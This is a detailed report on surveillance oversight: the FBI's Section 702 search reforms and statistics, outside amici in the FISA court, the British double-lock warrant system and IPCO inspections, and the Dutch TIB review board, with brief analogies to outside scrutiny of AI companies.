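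The FBI's first response achieved little. From 2019, users had to give a reason before they could read the results of a search for an American, but they could pick one from a menu. NSD kept finding serious violations in 2020 and 2021. FBI staff had searched for people arrested in connection with protests in summer 2020, people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and doubted that choosing from a menu counted as a written statement of facts. The FBI had also reported that its staff ran no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of a crime over a three-month period, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

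### The changes from 2021

The FBI made its more effective changes under pressure from the court and the leadership of the Justice Department.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June–August 2021 | FBI systems leave out Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include it |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve any batch of 100 or more searches; from September 2023, any batch at all |
| Autumn 2021 | Users must write their own reason before reading the results of a search for an American; from September 2023, before running it |
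| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches about politicians, journalists and some other sensitive subjects |
| June 2023 | Staff face escalating penalties for repeated careless searches |
| April 2024 | RISAA requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, with an exception for threats to life, and the Justice Department to audit every one |

The new default probably had the largest effect. Many users had been searching Section 702 data without realising it, and the change stopped most of these accidental searches. The court compared the three months after the change with an earlier three-month period and saw no other apparent explanation for the "precipitous decline" in searches for Americans.

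Requiring lawyers to approve batches of searches also seems to have worked. NSD had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. Since the FBI extended the rule to every batch in September 2023, NSD has found only two batch searches that did not meet the standard. The number of batches also fell from 51 in the spring of 2022 to none in the winter of 2023–24.

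The deputy director's approval is harder to assess. The FBI records only approved requests, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate or study the rejected cases. Paul Abbate, who was deputy director until January 2025, told investigators that he asked for more information, sent some requests back for narrowing, and refused several. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals.

The FBI rarely penalized employees for improper searches. Between June 2023 and November 2024 it ruled on more than 800 cases of improper searches and found negligence in six. One of the six employees had labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing down a reason. All six lost access to Section 702 data and had to retrain. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

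### How many searches the FBI ran

ODNI publishes an annual count of the FBI's searches for Americans. Each count covers December to November, the reporting cycle the court set.

| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The 2021 peak is misleading because most of the increase came from batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. But the 2025 total was still 99% lower than the 2020 total.

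Older reports give higher numbers because the FBI used to count repeated searches separately. By that method, the total fell from 3.4 million in 2021 to about 204,000 in 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article. When it reported the 2022 figures, the FBI began counting each search term only once per year. The table uses the newer method throughout.

The newer method can still overstate the number of Americans involved. If a batch of 50 terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. One person may also account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses. But the count misses searches that users wrongly label as being for foreigners, which made up over 90% of the more than 60,000 labelling errors NSD found in 2021.

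### Who measured compliance

The share of searches that followed the rules also improved. The main figures come from the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing and from NSD.

| Measured by | Period | Searches reviewed | Met the search standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI auditors | April 2020–March 2021 | Sample of 2,159 | 82% |
| FBI auditors | July 2021–March 2022 | Sample of 558 | 96% |
| NSD | 2021 | Those it chose to review | About 91% |
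| NSD | 2022 | Those it chose to review | About 97% |
| NSD | April 2024–April 2025 | All 9,089 labelled as searches for Americans | 99.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The FBI's auditors included searches of data from individual FISA warrants, and their samples included some searches for information about foreigners. NSD's 9,089 searches include repeats, so the total is higher than the annual counts. Also counting breaches of procedure, such as failing to get a lawyer's approval, lowers NSD's last figure to 98.6%.

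Other official rates are similar. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, reported 98.5% for April to November 2024 in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives 98.9% for searches that NSD reviewed. Several of the figures rest on the same lawyers' decisions, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. DOJ OIG relied on NSD's conclusions and did not examine individual searches.

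NSD is independent of the FBI, though both belong to the Justice Department, and it has a long record of reporting violations to the court. But its lawyers work from logs the FBI supplies and have no direct access to the search systems. In August 2024 they learned of a filter that let users pick out someone who had been in contact with a target and read that person's messages. NSD concluded that using the filter was itself a search. The FBI's main system had never recorded it as one, so users had not needed a written reason or a lawyer's approval, and nobody could reconstruct how often they had used it on Americans. NSD thought most of these searches would have met the standard, since the filter only narrowed down the results of an earlier search. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it after changing the system to record its use.

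An audit of every recorded search had therefore missed a whole category of searches. NSD also checks samples of the searches that users label as about foreigners. In the year after RISAA, roughly 0.6% of those it reviewed were about Americans.

### Better judgement or fewer searches?

The share of improper searches fell from 9.4% of those NSD reviewed in 2021 to under 1% after RISAA. It would have stayed about the same if staff had cut back on searches at random. The remaining mistakes were also less serious. Of the 68 searches that failed the standard in the year after RISAA, 37 contained typing errors and 13 were too broad, mostly because users forgot to apply limits that a lawyer had approved. Only 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. Either staff understood the rules better or lawyers were stopping bad searches before they happened.

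But staff also ran far fewer proper searches. If the rates NSD found applied to every search in ODNI's count, about 115,700 searches would have met the standard in 2022 and about 5,500 in 2024, a fall of 95%. The change of default cannot explain much of this fall, because the FBI made it before the 2022 reporting year began.

Some of the searches that agents stopped running were probably of little use, since many searches return nothing. PCLOB's staff thought that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents might also be missing threats. Witnesses told DOJ OIG about long approval forms, "audit fatigue" and colleagues' fear of "FISA jail", their name for losing access after a mistake. None of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. At the time of DOJ OIG's review, none of the three bodies (DOJ OIG, the FBI and NSD) had analysed the causes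 of the decline.

The lower number is itself an improvement for privacy, as the FISA court observed in April 2024, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement. Auditors can find searches that agents should not have run, but they have no log of searches that agents should have run and did not. The refusal-rate formula has the same gap, because it counts sound requests that a reviewer wrongly refuses but not those that people are too afraid to make.

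The 2025 figures suggest that the FBI may be becoming somewhat less cautious. Searches rose 34%, which ODNI called a slight increase. Over the same year, searches about sensitive subjects such as political, media and religious figures rose from 227 to 839, according to PCLOB. These searches may all have been justified, but abuse would do the most damage in this category.

### RISAA and the lapse of Section 702

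RISAA turned many of the FBI's existing policies into law, including the new default, written reasons, annual training, approval of batch and sensitive searches, and escalating penalties. Its main additions were requirements to approve and audit every search for an American. It also banned searches solely to find evidence of a crime, except to deal with threats to life or meet legal duties such as disclosing evidence to a defendant. Political appointees may not help approve batch or sensitive searches, and the FBI must generally tell members of Congress if it searches for them.

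Congress did not require a warrant, so the approval still comes from inside the FBI. Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Keep Pushing*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that in the spring of 2026 some lawmakers from both parties were holding out for a rule that the FBI must show probable cause before it reads Americans' communications. Many senior intelligence officials have argued that a warrant rule would slow investigations. A court in New York has ruled that searching stored Section 702 data is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025). The high compliance rates do not settle this dispute, because they measure whether staff followed the FBI's search standard, which does not require probable cause.

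The internal controls also depend on staff and funding. At the time of DOJ OIG's review, the unit of the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing that reviews searches had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told the office's staff that their office would become part of another division, and the office's head resigned the next month. RISAA's requirement to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. DOJ OIG urged NSD to continue the audits anyway, noting that oversight had brought the earlier violations to light.

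RISAA had renewed Section 702 for only two years. When that renewal expired in April 2026, Congress passed a short extension and then another to 12 June. Opposition in both parties defeated a further attempt, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the authority lapsed. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported a month later that lawmakers seemed in no hurry to restore it, with few legislative days left before the August recess.

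Despite the lapse, the law allows collection to continue until the FISA court's latest yearly approval expires, and companies must keep supplying data until then (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this in court. The FISA court approves the FBI's search rules along with the collection, so those rules should remain in force for at least as long.

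## Outside lawyers in the US surveillance court

The FBI's reforms changed how agents prepare and check their work, but the judge still usually hears only from the government. Congress had tried to fix that in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which gave the FISA court a pool of outside amici, who must be eligible for security clearances.

### How an amicus enters a case

The presiding judges of the FISA court and its court of review jointly choose the pool, so the Justice Department does not choose its own critics. The act requires at least five members. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists twelve as of 2023, including several technologists. Among the lawyers, David Kris and Mary McCord had each run the Justice Department's National Security Division, and Marc Zwillinger had represented Yahoo in its 2007 challenge.

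A judge must appoint an amicus when the judge thinks a request raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. In any other case the judge may appoint one. The judge therefore decides whether a request needs an opponent before any opponent has seen it. Similarly, a company that called in outside critics only when its own safety staff noticed something new would get no outside criticism of the new problems its staff missed.

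An amicus advises the court and doesn't represent the target. ODNI says the amicus provides, "as appropriate", arguments for protecting privacy and civil liberties, information about intelligence methods or technology, or help with anything else relevant. The amicus may read the application, earlier rulings and whatever else the court considers relevant, but has no right to search the FBI's files. In 2015, an amicus reviewing the Section 702 programme received the court's orders, the government's explanatory memorandum and the proposed procedures, along with a briefing from the judge and the court's staff.

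An amicus also cannot appeal. The government can appeal a refusal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, but an amicus who loses must rely on the judges to refer the question to that court. They did so in January 2018, in a dispute over public access to the surveillance court's opinions. The judges were closely split on whether the groups seeking access had standing, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Misc. 13-08 Opinion* (2020). The higher court took the question four days later and appointed Laura Donohue, a Georgetown law professor, as amicus. A mistaken approval will therefore usually stand unless the judges themselves have doubts.

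Since 2024, RISAA has required the court to appoint an amicus whenever it reviews the government's certifications under Section 702, which set out the kinds of intelligence the government may collect, unless the court finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The act also lets the court appoint more than one amicus to a case and requires it to have attorneys review wiretap applications, which its staff lawyers were already doing.

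The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) gives an example of the new procedure. The government submitted three renewed certifications on 17 January 2025. Four days later the court appointed two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, and told them which questions to address. They filed their brief in three weeks, and the government responded nine days after that. The court ruled on 18 March, the last day the law allowed.

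### How often the court appoints one

Each year, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish the number of appointments and the names of the people appointed. Its reports list four appointments for 2022, none for 2023, and seven for 2024, shared among five people. The court made two appointments on 21 January 2025 and may have made more that year. Published cases also show appointments in 2015, 2016 and 2018.

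Even fewer cases had an amicus than these small numbers suggest, because the office counts each person separately. If all seven appointments in 2024 had been in different cases, they would have covered about 2% of that year's 352 applications. The judges made no exceptions that year by finding that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay, so they must have thought that very few requests raised a new legal question.

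The reform could also work even if the court appoints no amicus. The government might drop or rewrite a request after learning that the court was considering an amicus, to avoid having to argue over a new legal theory. The administrative office has reported such cases since 2017, and there were none in 2024.

### Arguments that lost, and one that later won

Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, was also the amicus in 2015. The court had read drafts of that year's Section 702 certifications and concluded they would probably raise a novel or significant question, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Jeffress objected to the rules that let FBI staff search the data for evidence of ordinary crimes. The government had collected the messages for foreign intelligence, Jeffress argued, and these searches went far beyond that purpose. One remedy would be to require staff to write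 a justification for each search about an American.

Judge Thomas Hogan rejected the argument in November 2015 and approved the rules. He thought there was only a remote risk that an agent on an unrelated criminal case would read Section 702 data. But he also ordered the FBI to report each time its staff reviewed information about an American after a search not meant to find foreign intelligence.

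Three years later, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) ruled that the FBI's search rules were unlawful as its staff applied them. It also found that the FBI was failing to keep the records the law required of searches about Americans. New amici had again pressed for written justifications, and this time the court agreed that these justifications would help to fix the problem. The government appealed, and the court of review upheld the ruling on records in 2019.

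This is the clearest case of an outsider's idea becoming a rule, but the argument wasn't enough on its own. By 2018 the court also had evidence of large numbers of improper searches, which it had lacked in 2015. Even then, the FBI at first gave its staff only a menu of ready-made reasons.

In 2016, Zwillinger lost a different kind of case, about pen registers, which record the numbers that someone dials. The legal test for them is easy to meet, since the court does not have to apply a probable cause standard (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The government also wanted the digits that callers press after a call connects, which can include bank account numbers and passwords. Zwillinger argued that the law did not allow the government to collect these. The court of review sided with the government, provided that investigators generally do not use any digits that turn out to be the content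 of a communication.

### The surveillance technique refused in January 2025

In January 2025 the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. The court had appointed an amicus because the request raised new legal questions, according to a July announcement (ODNI, 2025). It found that the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or was about to use, *each* phone, account or place the FBI wanted to monitor.

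The government has kept the details secret, though the technique would presumably have reached accounts or devices with no proven link to the target. ODNI's announcement does not include the amicus's arguments or mention a revised request, so the amicus's influence on this refusal is unknown.

The case also shows how the official figures can omit a refusal. The Justice Department reported no refusals among the final applications it filed in 2025. The FBI's request may have been the one wiretap application still pending at the end of 2024, in which case it would not belong in the 2025 total.

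### The counternarcotics certification

The court's other notable refusal of 2025 is much better documented. RISAA had added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and the government proposed a new Section 702 certification, Certification D, mainly for drugs. The court appointed Jeffress and Mayo as amici in December 2024. On 20 February 2025 it declined to approve the certification.

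The court did not object to the breadth of the programme. The National Security Agency (NSA) could target a foreigner abroad who was likely to have information about the trade in opioids or cocaine, even if the person had no connection to a foreign power. The amici had relied on the "plain and ordinary meaning" of the new drug clause. The court held that the information only had to *relate to* the country's ability to protect itself from the trade, and did not have to concern production, distribution or financing directly. The amici had presumably wanted a narrower reading, so they seem to have lost the largest question in the case.

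The government lost on the treatment of Americans whose messages the programme would pick up. Information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is *necessary* to protect the country, which is a stricter test than whether it "relates to" protecting the country. The rules that the NSA and CIA proposed for searching and sharing the data did not state the stricter test or explain how to apply it. The government replied that the rules incorporated the legal definition and that its staff knew the difference.

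The court had accepted similar wording five months earlier for the three main certifications, but those limited the intelligence sought to specified subjects such as foreign governments and terrorist groups. Certification D covered much less important people, and the court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would contain no foreign intelligence. For Certification D, it found the vague wording unlawful under both FISA and the Fourth Amendment.

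The judge was also concerned about ordinary policing. Before the agencies passed on evidence of some drug crimes by Americans, a senior official had to find in writing that the evidence involved large quantities or unusually lethal drugs, and that sharing it was necessary to protect against serious crime. That safeguard did not cover crimes involving the drugs the certification was about, and the court suggested extending it to those crimes.

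The government amended the NSA and CIA rules to address the court's comments, according to ODNI (2025), and the court approved the certification on 9 April. The seven-week delay was short for a programme of this size. "Denial" is also a strong word, since the law lets the government either correct the faults or not start the collection. But the court did get the rules changed before any collection began.

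The amici's share of the credit is uncertain. In its March opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court recounts the February objections at length but attributes none of them to Jeffress and Mayo. In the March case, the two amici conceded most of the issues. They told the court that the latest revisions raised no legal concerns and that, under its own precedents, the procedures satisfied the Fourth Amendment. The judge pressed the government harder on whether an automated NSA search system met the search standard, a question the court had not put to the amici. The judge wrote that the government's conclusion that the system did was not "fully supported" and that the government would have to supply more information.

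### The case for wider appointment

Advocates of a larger role for outside lawyers point to requests the court reviews without an amicus, such as the Carter Page applications. Surveillance of a suspected foreign agent is not a new legal question, so the court had no duty to appoint an amicus, however sensitive the target.

Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, proposed to close this gap in 2020. Under their amendment, the court would normally have appointed an amicus for requests that raised serious free-speech concerns or involved political candidates, religious groups or the news media. Amici would have seen more of the government's material and could have asked the court to send a ruling to the court of review. The amendment would also have required the government to disclose evidence that weakened its case.

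The Senate adopted the amendment by 77 votes to 19 in May 2020, but it never became law because the bill carrying it failed. The Justice Department opposed the amended bill, President Trump threatened to veto it, and House leaders cancelled a planned vote. The bill would have renewed an expanded power to demand business records, which had lapsed that March. That power was never restored, and the Justice Department still works mostly under the narrower 1998 version. RISAA later adopted the duty to disclose unfavourable evidence, but ODNI's summary of RISAA's court reforms mentions neither amici for politically sensitive requests nor any right to seek an appeal.

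John Bates, a former presiding judge of the FISA court, set out the main objections to a full-time privacy advocate in a January 2014 letter to Congress, which was considering creating one. Bates argued that most applications depend on the facts about one person, so an advocate who can't speak to the target or investigate independently would have little to add. He also argued that regular opposition would slow the court down and might make agencies less candid with the judges.

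The objection about delay is partly right. Three weeks for a brief is reasonable for a yearly programme but far too long for a wiretap on someone who may be planning an attack. The burden on the court would be lighter now than when Bates wrote, because there are far fewer wiretap and search requests. In 2025 there were about five a week, and only some would have met the Lee-Leahy test. The objection about secrecy is weaker, because the court has shared classified papers with amici since 2015 and RISAA has made candour a legal duty regardless of who is reading.

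Bates's point about facts is the hardest to answer. An amicus in the Page case could have asked who was paying Christopher Steele, or why the FBI trusted his reports. But the most damaging evidence was in files the FBI had not shown the judge, and an amicus who read only the application would have missed it. Lee and Leahy's amendment at least paired the extra lawyers with extra disclosure. Adding lawyers alone would mostly have improved the legal argument, but the errors in those applications were factual.

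### Why the refusal figures don't settle it

The refusals in the official figures after 2015 are not evidence that the amici made a difference, because the same act created both the amici and the count of refused drafts, leaving no comparable series from before the reform. The closest earlier figure is Judge Walton's 24% for the summer of 2013, which used a broader definition of a change. In 2016, with amici available, judges changed or refused 23% of wiretap and search requests, so there is no sign of a jump.

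Figures from recent years support the same conclusion. Judges changed or refused 26% of requests both in 2023, when they appointed no amici, and in 2024, when they made seven appointments. So few appointments could hardly have changed the overall rate. The Page scandal, the FBI's own reforms and the steep fall in requests could also have affected it.

The few cases that had an amicus are better evidence. The court is known to have decided three of them between January and March 2025, and it refused two. Over the whole year, it refused 7% of all wiretap and search requests in full or in part. But judges appoint amici when a request already looks legally doubtful, so they would probably have refused a larger share of these requests than of others even without an amicus. Isolating the amicus's effect would require comparing these cases with similarly novel requests that judges decided without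 one, and since 2015 the law has been designed to leave very few of those.

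## Independent approval of warrants in Britain and the Netherlands

American judges have approved national-security wiretaps since 1978. Britain and the Netherlands left the decision to ministers until 2018, when each country added an independent reviewer. Agencies there now need approval from both the minister and the reviewer. Although the two systems look much alike on paper, the Dutch reviewers refused about 3.6% of requests in 2024, and the British reviewers refused about 0.2%.

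### The double lock

Until 2018 a British minister, usually the Home Secretary, decided alone whether MI5 (the domestic security service) or the police could listen to someone's phone calls. A senior judge inspected a selection of the warrants afterwards. Supporters argued that a minister answers to Parliament and understands the threats. But the minister is also responsible for preventing attacks, and will be blamed far more for failing to stop a bomber than for approving an unnecessary wiretap.

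The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced the double lock. A minister still decides first, or a police chief does if the police want to hack a device. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. These judges work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, whose office also inspects the agencies afterwards.

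The judge reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and that the intrusion is proportionate to its purpose. Under the act, the judge must apply the principles of judicial review, the procedure by which British courts check government decisions. Judges can probably stop more than just irrational decisions, because courts look closely at proportionality when a decision affects privacy. Critics had feared a weaker test, limited to irrationality, while Parliament was debating the act. The judge still checks the minister's decision rather than making a new one but, unlike a FISA court judge, can refuse a warrant because its likely benefit doesn't justify the intrusion.

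A judge who refuses must give written reasons. The applicant can then revise the request and try again or, unless Leveson made the decision personally, ask Leveson to decide. In an emergency, surveillance can start before a judge approves it, but a judge must rule within three working days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the judge can order the agency to destroy what it collected. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from Leveson's office, IPCO, classes 829 of the 6,086 targeted interception and hacking warrants in 2024 as urgent, or about one in seven.

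### Thirteen refusals in a year

The judges made 7,215 decisions in 2024 in which they could have refused. They refused 13 times, or 0.18%.

| Type of request | Decisions | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference (hacking) | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 1 |
| Bulk interception, hacking and communications data | 80 | 0 |
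| Keeping confidential lawyer–client material | 144 | 3 |
| Other | 222 | 0 |

Judges can also ask for more information before they decide. In 2024 they sought it from outside their own office in 93 cases, and most of these applicants won approval by supplying enough detail or revising the request. Refusals and queries together come to at most 1.5% of decisions. In the same year the FISA court changed or refused 26% of wiretap and search requests. Part of the difference is that the American figure includes small changes to an order, for which the British figure has no equivalent category. British agencies can also consult the office informally, and refusal figures don't include these exchanges. In 2024 the intelligence agencies asked it to look at draft requests under a new power over datasets with little expected privacy, and it objected to how they had defined the categories.

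IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) attributes the small number of refusals to careful applicants and rigorous judges. This could be right, as agencies may bring only requests they expect to win, but lenient judges would also refuse few applications. The judges' workload gives some reason to doubt the report's explanation. In October 2024 Leveson cut the number of judges from 15 to 13 and each judge's commitment from 90 days a year to 80, which leaves 1,040 judge-days for about 7,200 decisions and their other duties. At about seven decisions a day, a judge can read each application properly but has little time to investigate its claims.

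The judges refused a much larger share of requests to keep confidential lawyer-client messages that an agency had picked up than of other requests. For these requests, a judge considers the material itself and decides whether the public interest in keeping it outweighs the interest in confidentiality. Judges refused three of these 144 requests (2.1%) and ten of the other 7,071 (0.14%). Three is a small number, and these requests are unusually sensitive, but the higher rate is what one would expect if reviewers refuse more often when they see the evidence and make the decision themselves.

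Many decisions to intrude on people's privacy never reach a judge. In 2024 ministers alone approved 436 warrants for the intelligence agencies to interfere with property. Without outside approval, public bodies also authorised 7,157 cases of directed surveillance, such as following a suspect in the street.

### Approving requests for phone records

Communications data shows who contacted whom, when, and from where, but usually not what they said. Police use it routinely, and the 345,567 authorisations to obtain it in 2024 made up 95% of all the authorisations and warrants the commissioner's office counted.

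A senior officer in the same police force used to approve requests for communications data, so forces were reviewing their own requests. In 2016 the European Court of Justice ruled that a court or an independent authority should normally approve access to such data. Britain responded in 2019 by setting up the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, where specially trained civil servants make the decisions. The office merged with Leveson's in March 2024 and handled roughly 300,000 authorisations that year. Public bodies still approve the most urgent requests themselves, and many national-security requests also bypass the office.

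The civil servants seem to turn back far more requests than the judges do. Public bodies submitted 349,097 applications in 2025 and the office authorised 316,961, about 9% fewer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). This gap is only a rough guide to the refusal rate, because the office returns many applications for more work and the two totals may not cover exactly the same requests. But a high refusal rate would fit the selection argument. A request for phone records takes much less effort to prepare than a wiretap application, so an officer has less reason to hold back a doubtful one.

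These figures begin with the new office, so we can't tell from them how often police officers used to reject their colleagues' requests. Error reports cover both periods. In 2018, the last full year of internal approval, police, other public bodies and phone companies reported 903 errors that led to the disclosure of data. They reported 1,005 in 2020 and 1,730 in 2024. As a share of authorisations, errors rose from 0.40% in 2020 to 0.50% in 2024. Better reporting may account for some of the increase, but there is no sign that outside approval reduced mistakes.

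Most errors happen when someone swaps two characters in a phone number or an internet address. The approver sees a valid-looking number and a good reason for wanting the records, and cannot tell that the number belongs to a stranger. In several cases in 2024, police officers trying to save someone in crisis went to the wrong address. The Home Office and its partners had developed a more suitable remedy in 2017, a set of checks in which a second person rechecks the details.

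Outside approval did not lead police to make fewer requests either. Their applications rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024, while the FBI's searches for Americans fell by 99% in a similar period, after its internal reforms.

Each application carries a priority, and the office aims to decide the most urgent kind it handles within six working hours. Inspectors also found that some public bodies were misusing this priority to get faster decisions. The share of requests marked this way more than doubled after 2019, reaching 25% in April 2024. The office complained to police chiefs, and by November the share had fallen to 18%. Routine requests had waited longer in the meantime.

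### What inspectors add

British oversight continues after approval. The commissioner's inspectors made 393 visits in 2024, including 157 to police and law enforcement agencies and 36 to the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. They read the records, interview staff and check how agencies handle the material they collect. A panel of outside technologists advises the judges and joins some inspections. Its members went to MI5, MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and GCHQ (the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency).

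Inspectors sometimes find that inadequate applications were approved. In 2024 the prison service obtained an authorisation for intrusive surveillance with an application that did not clearly describe the equipment or say where staff would put it. The minister reportedly received an oral briefing instead, although the rules require the information in writing. IPCO found that the application lacked the detail needed to show that the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. In its account, IPCO does not say whether a judge saw the request.

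Agencies must also report their own errors. The intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222 the year before. Much of the increase came from MI5, whose reported errors in searching bulk personal datasets rose from 43 to 113 after it began auditing its staff's written justifications more thoroughly. Most of those errors were typing mistakes. Likewise, a company that reports more safety incidents may have become more careless or may have started checking more thoroughly.

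An agency that finds one mistake may find others if it goes back to check. After MI5 discovered that a hidden camera had kept operating after its authorisation ended, it reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases. No judge could have caught these by reading the original applications, because MI5 made the mistakes later.

The government can change a rule after the commissioner finds that an agency has breached it. In a 2023 inspection, the commissioner's office found that MI5 had arrangements for companies to volunteer communications data. An official code barred agencies from inviting such disclosures if the company would need an exemption from data-protection law. MI5 and GCHQ argued that no exemption was needed, because customers could learn from published laws that a company might share their data. Leveson called this "wholly unrealistic" and ruled that both agencies had made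 an error. But he also saw merit in their argument that nobody could follow the rule strictly. The government removed the rule from the code in June 2025, though Parliament had a chance to consider the change.

The Home Secretary funds the office and also signs many of the warrants that the judges review. The office received £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4% less than the year before, and warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

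### When the applicant withholds the facts

The commissioner can demand documents, but first has to know they exist. In November 2023 inspectors at the Foreign Office noticed that applications for some overseas operations cited internal assessments the inspectors had never seen. They asked for the documents, and officials refused. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary also refused, saying the papers were outside the commissioner's remit. Officials offered a summary of the minister's conclusions instead.

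No public authority had previously refused the commissioner a document. Leveson made a formal demand and asked the next Foreign Secretary to reconsider, and in September, ten months after the dispute began, the Foreign Office handed over the papers. The commissioner won because the law gives him power to compel disclosure and because the applications happened to mention the documents. If an AI company's outside assessors had only a contract, they might have to accept a summary instead of the documents.

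A more serious failure of candour concerned MI5's handling of intercepted data. In 2019 MI5 admitted to the commissioner's office that it had kept this data on computer systems without adequate controls over copying and deletion. Judges had been approving warrants on MI5's assurance that it had proper safeguards. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled in 2023 that MI5 had broken the law for years and should have reported the problem much sooner.

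Later problems with storage also emerged slowly. In 2023 the commissioner's office asked MI5 and GCHQ to audit the portable devices that might hold intercepted data. Both agencies were unable to find a considerable number of them, though most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that by the time of the commissioner's next report, GCHQ put its own losses "in the thousands". Leveson complained that GCHQ still did not clearly understand how many devices were missing or where they were. GCHQ said the problem was poor record-keeping and that it had fixed the system. An overseer who relies on the agency's inventory cannot easily tell a lost device from a badly recorded one.

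The most damaging case concerned an MI5 informant known as Agent X, a neo-Nazi accused of attacking his partner. The government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying him, and the partner brought a claim over her treatment. MI5 said in sworn evidence that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that anyone is an informant, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that Agent X worked for MI5, as Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*.

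In July 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had misled two courts, the commissioner and the special advocates, according to a statement to Parliament by the then Prime Minister (Starmer (2025), in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*). Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who, unlike the FISA court's amici, argue for a person shut out of a secret hearing. But they too had only MI5's version of a private conversation, whereas the journalist could contradict MI5 because he or she had taken part in it.

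Leveson's deputy, John Goldring, then investigated. The officer had known throughout what he had done and failed to report it, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*. Others at MI5 also knew but allowed a false account to become accepted. Goldring called the failures "serious and systemic". The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised urgent action to strengthen oversight of MI5. In November, the High Court decided that neither MI5 nor its staff would face proceedings for contempt of court, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The head of MI5 apologised again.

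Inspectors don't always learn about surveillance by asking directly. The Police Service of Northern Ireland did not tell inspectors about surveillance operations it had run, even though they specifically asked about any activities involving journalists. It informed the commissioner only in 2025, after the operations had become public, according to The Detail's *Watchdog kept in dark as PSNI spied on journalists*.

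Even a candid applicant can be wrong. GCHQ wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism because an unusual internet application had made one of its methods for finding suspects unreliable. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, copied their devices and took their biometric data. Martin reported that the commissioner's office concluded GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A judge who asked every sensible question would therefore not have uncovered it.

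### The Dutch board

The Netherlands has two intelligence agencies, a general one (AIVD) and a military one (MIVD). Before either can tap a phone or hack a computer, the responsible minister must give permission. Since 2018, an independent board, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), has then made a binding decision on whether the minister's permission was lawful. Two of its three members have long experience as judges. The third is a technical expert who votes on every case, unlike the British panel, which advises from outside.

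The board applies five tests. The agency must need the power, the harm must not be out of proportion to the goal, there must be no milder way to achieve it, the operation must be as targeted as possible, and the request must meet the law's formal requirements. Permission usually lasts three months, after which the agency has to apply again. The board receives almost 100 requests a week and decides 96% of them within a week of the minister's approval.

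In 2024 the board ruled on a record 4,445 requests, over 30% more than in 2023 (TIB, 2025). It found 159 (3.6%) unlawful, according to Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*. In 2025 it refused 206 of 4,615 requests (4.5%).

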